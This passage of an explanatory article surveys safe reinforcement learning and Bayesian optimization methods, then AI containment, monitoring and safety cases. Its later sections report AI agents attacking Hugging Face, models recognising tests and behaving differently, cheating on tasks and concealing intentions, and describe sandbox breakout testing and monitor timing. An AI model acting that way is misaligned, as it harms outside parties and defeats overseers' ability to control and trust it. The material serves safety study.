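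With GP models, ActSafe violated no constraints while learning about a pendulum and a cart with a pole over ten episodes. A variant that planned with the GP's mean and ignored its uncertainty violated them. This is good evidence that accounting for uncertainty kept ActSafe safe, although both systems are small.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replace the GP with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same data. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. No theorem guarantees that the real system lies within the range of their predictions. With five networks, for example, the real system would be worse than all of them in one case out of six, even if it were no more unusual than a sixth network would be.

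This version also cannot be safe from the start. As and colleagues consider it impractical to ensure safety with a randomly initialised network, so they allow 200,000 warm-up steps, less than 5 percent of the data, without penalising unsafe behaviour. After the warm-up, ActSafe violated constraints much less than the methods they compared it with and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. In a separate set of tasks with rare rewards, it violated the constraint once. The neural version therefore still plans for the worst plausible model but loses the guarantee, and its safety results exclude the warm-up.

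### A fallback policy for a race car

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, replaces the warm-up with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old data. While a new policy runs, the algorithm keeps a running total of the costs so far and adds a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it took the proposed action and then switched to the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 10, a cost so far of 4 and an estimate of 5, the new policy may continue. If the estimate rises to 6.5, it may not. (The actual rule gives later costs less weight.)

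The new policy can try risky behaviour in a learned simulation, where an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have intervened. It therefore learns to avoid intervention unless intervention is the best option. Wendl and colleagues prove that real episodes stay within the budget with high probability. They also bound the total reward lost over the run, which ActSafe's theorem does not. Their bound on the average loss tends to zero only if the information gain grows more slowly than the seventh root of the number of episodes. The squared exponential kernel meets this condition, but the common Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 does not, whatever the number of dimensions.

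The proof again requires a known norm bound and known Lipschitz constants. To be pessimistic about uncertainty, the algorithm adds to each step's cost a large penalty proportional to the model's standard deviation. With four state variables, a maximum cost of 1, a discount factor of 0.99, a multiplier of 5 and noise of 0.1, the theorem's factor for this penalty is about 15,000. A standard deviation of 0.001 would then add 15 to the cost of a single step, so the cautious policy would almost always be in control.

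Wendl and colleagues use a neural ensemble in their experiments and report that its uncertainty estimates were reliable. Their most demanding test used a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its cost budget throughout learning and ended with roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy. This is better evidence than a simulation, but five runs cannot establish a low failure rate.

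SOOPER also gives a weaker kind of guarantee than SafeOpt, because it limits only an expected total cost. As future work, Wendl and colleagues list both constraints that must hold with high probability in particular states and learning in systems that cannot be reset.

### Deep kernels and Bayesian last layers

A deep kernel keeps the GP but first passes each input x through a neural network, which turns it into a list of features φ(x). An ordinary kernel then compares the features. In the simplest case, a Bayesian last layer, the prediction is a weighted sum of the features, and only the weights in this sum have a probability distribution.

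This largely solves the computation problem. With m features and n measurements, fitting the last layer takes about nm² operations when n is much larger than m. For 200,000 measurements and 1,000 features, this is about 13,000 times fewer operations than an exact GP needs.

SafeOpt's proof still applies if the developer fixes the network before the search and knows a bound on the function's norm under the new kernel. If the network keeps learning during the search, the kernel depends on the noise in the readings, and the proof fails for the same reason it fails when lengthscales are refitted, as explained earlier.

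Even a fixed network can remove information that matters for safety. If it gives a safe and an unsafe input identical features, no function in the RKHS can assign them different scores, so no norm bound holds for the true safety function. A reading that certifies the safe input then also certifies the unsafe one. The uncertainty estimate does not reflect this error, because it is computed as if the features were right.

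### Tuning a few settings of a language model

GPs are much better suited to tuning a few settings around a large model. Suppose an agent has two settings, its temperature and the level of suspicion at which a monitor stops it, each scaled from 0 to 1. The agent may break its instructions in at most 2 percent of tasks. With only two settings, the grid is small and the computation takes almost no time.

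At the current settings, the developer finds violations in 1 percent of 5,000 tasks. The standard error is 0.14 percentage points, so allowing for three standard errors leaves a margin of 0.58 points below the limit. If the violation rate changes by at most 4 points over the whole range of a setting, the developer can move that setting by 0.145 of its range and stay within the limit. An engineer can judge whether the 4-point bound is plausible and check it against past tests. Even As and colleagues, who want to move beyond such methods, credit them with remarkable sample efficiency on real systems.

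The guarantee here limits the rate of violations. With a 2 percent limit, a trial of 5,000 tasks may contain 100 violations and still count as safe. That may be tolerable if a violation is an unhelpful answer, but not if it is an irreversible attack on another company's computers.

The developer may also have no need for a safe search. If all 5,000 tasks run on isolated machines with invented data, a bad setting harms nobody as long as the isolation works, and the developer can use an ordinary optimizer that respects the limit only in its final answer. SafeOpt is useful when the trials affect real users or equipment. This is probably one reason why it is rare in language model development, where people can do much of the tuning before release, though this explanation is an inference.

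Recent work that combines Bayesian optimization with language models has had aims other than safety. In *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025) search large collections of discrete candidates by training a language model to propose each candidate with the probability that it is the best. This avoids the computationally demanding search for the next trial. They also prove a regret bound, which limits the total shortfall in reward but does not rule out unsafe trials. In *Adaptive Acquisition Selection for Bayesian Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model helps choose the rule for selecting the next trial, using facts about the search such as the number of trials remaining and the GP's lengthscales.

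### Penalties in training and tests on held-out data

Developers who want to limit harm during training usually work with averages or penalties. A primal-dual method, for example, maximises

reward − λ · (average cost − d),

and adjusts λ as it goes. If the budget d is 0.02, the measured cost is 0.05 and the step size is 10, λ rises by 0.3, so the next update puts more weight on reducing the cost. Wendl and colleagues describe this as one of the standard approaches to fine-tuning control policies, and note that it has no safety guarantee during learning. The same formula can be used for a language model if another model scores its answers for harm. It scales to any number of weights because it needs only the direction in which to improve them, not a certificate for each new version.

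Another approach is to test the finished model on held-out data, which are examples not used in its training. If 1,000 randomly chosen examples produce 4 failures, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.9 percent. A developer who tries ten filter settings on the same examples before picking one has to allow for ten chances to be wrong, which raises that limit to about 1.3 percent.

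Neither figure depends on a kernel, a norm bound or the size of the model. The important assumption is that future inputs come from the same source as the test examples. It fails if users search for inputs that cause failures, or if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Developers are meant to track the latter under OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Held-out testing also has to let failures happen to count them, so it can't replace a safe search where even one failure is unacceptable.

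### Containment, monitoring and safety cases

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its safeguards. Those safeguards are designed to prevent harm if a model attempts something unsafe.

Containment keeps the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to other systems. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) argues for training frontier models with no live internet access. The company relies heavily on sandboxes in training because it cannot yet fully rely on the models' alignment. Teams of its strongest models try to break out to show where the barriers are weak. In the terms of Kim and colleagues' survey, a sandbox turns a safety constraint into a feasibility constraint, since a bad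 trial is wasted but hurts nobody. This works only while the sandbox holds, and OpenAI concludes from the Hugging Face attack that sandboxing alone is not enough.

OpenAI therefore adds monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the monitored work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious breach is a false alarm. Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing required for the work it covers.

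GoSafeOpt also interrupts trials, but it relies on a known limit to how far the robot can move between measurements. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on what an agent can do in 30 minutes. The September guidelines call for a system that can automatically pause a run before it leads to harm. This would shorten the delay, but the monitor would still have to recognise the danger.

OpenAI published those guidelines on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes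 it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover containment, monitoring and the training itself. Under them, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity, and hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders so that training does not teach the model to conceal its intentions. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment.

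A safety case is an argument that a system is safe, and it can use any kind of evidence, whereas SafeOpt's theorem applies only if its mathematical assumptions hold. Anthropic explained its preference for safety cases in 2024, writing that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is "probably infeasible". It hoped for a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

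Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects companies under commercial pressure to get approval based on unprincipled judgements. The blogger thezvi would welcome full adoption of OpenAI's list but does not think it would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

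Long (2026) writes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers must start with a boundary between the system and its environment, a description of the conditions in which the system will operate, and a definition of harm. He argues that meeting these requirements for highly capable AI immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. A SafeOpt user has to supply the same information, in the form of a fixed system to test, conditions that do not drift, and a measured quantity with a threshold. An engineer can write all of this down for a drone controller in an afternoon.
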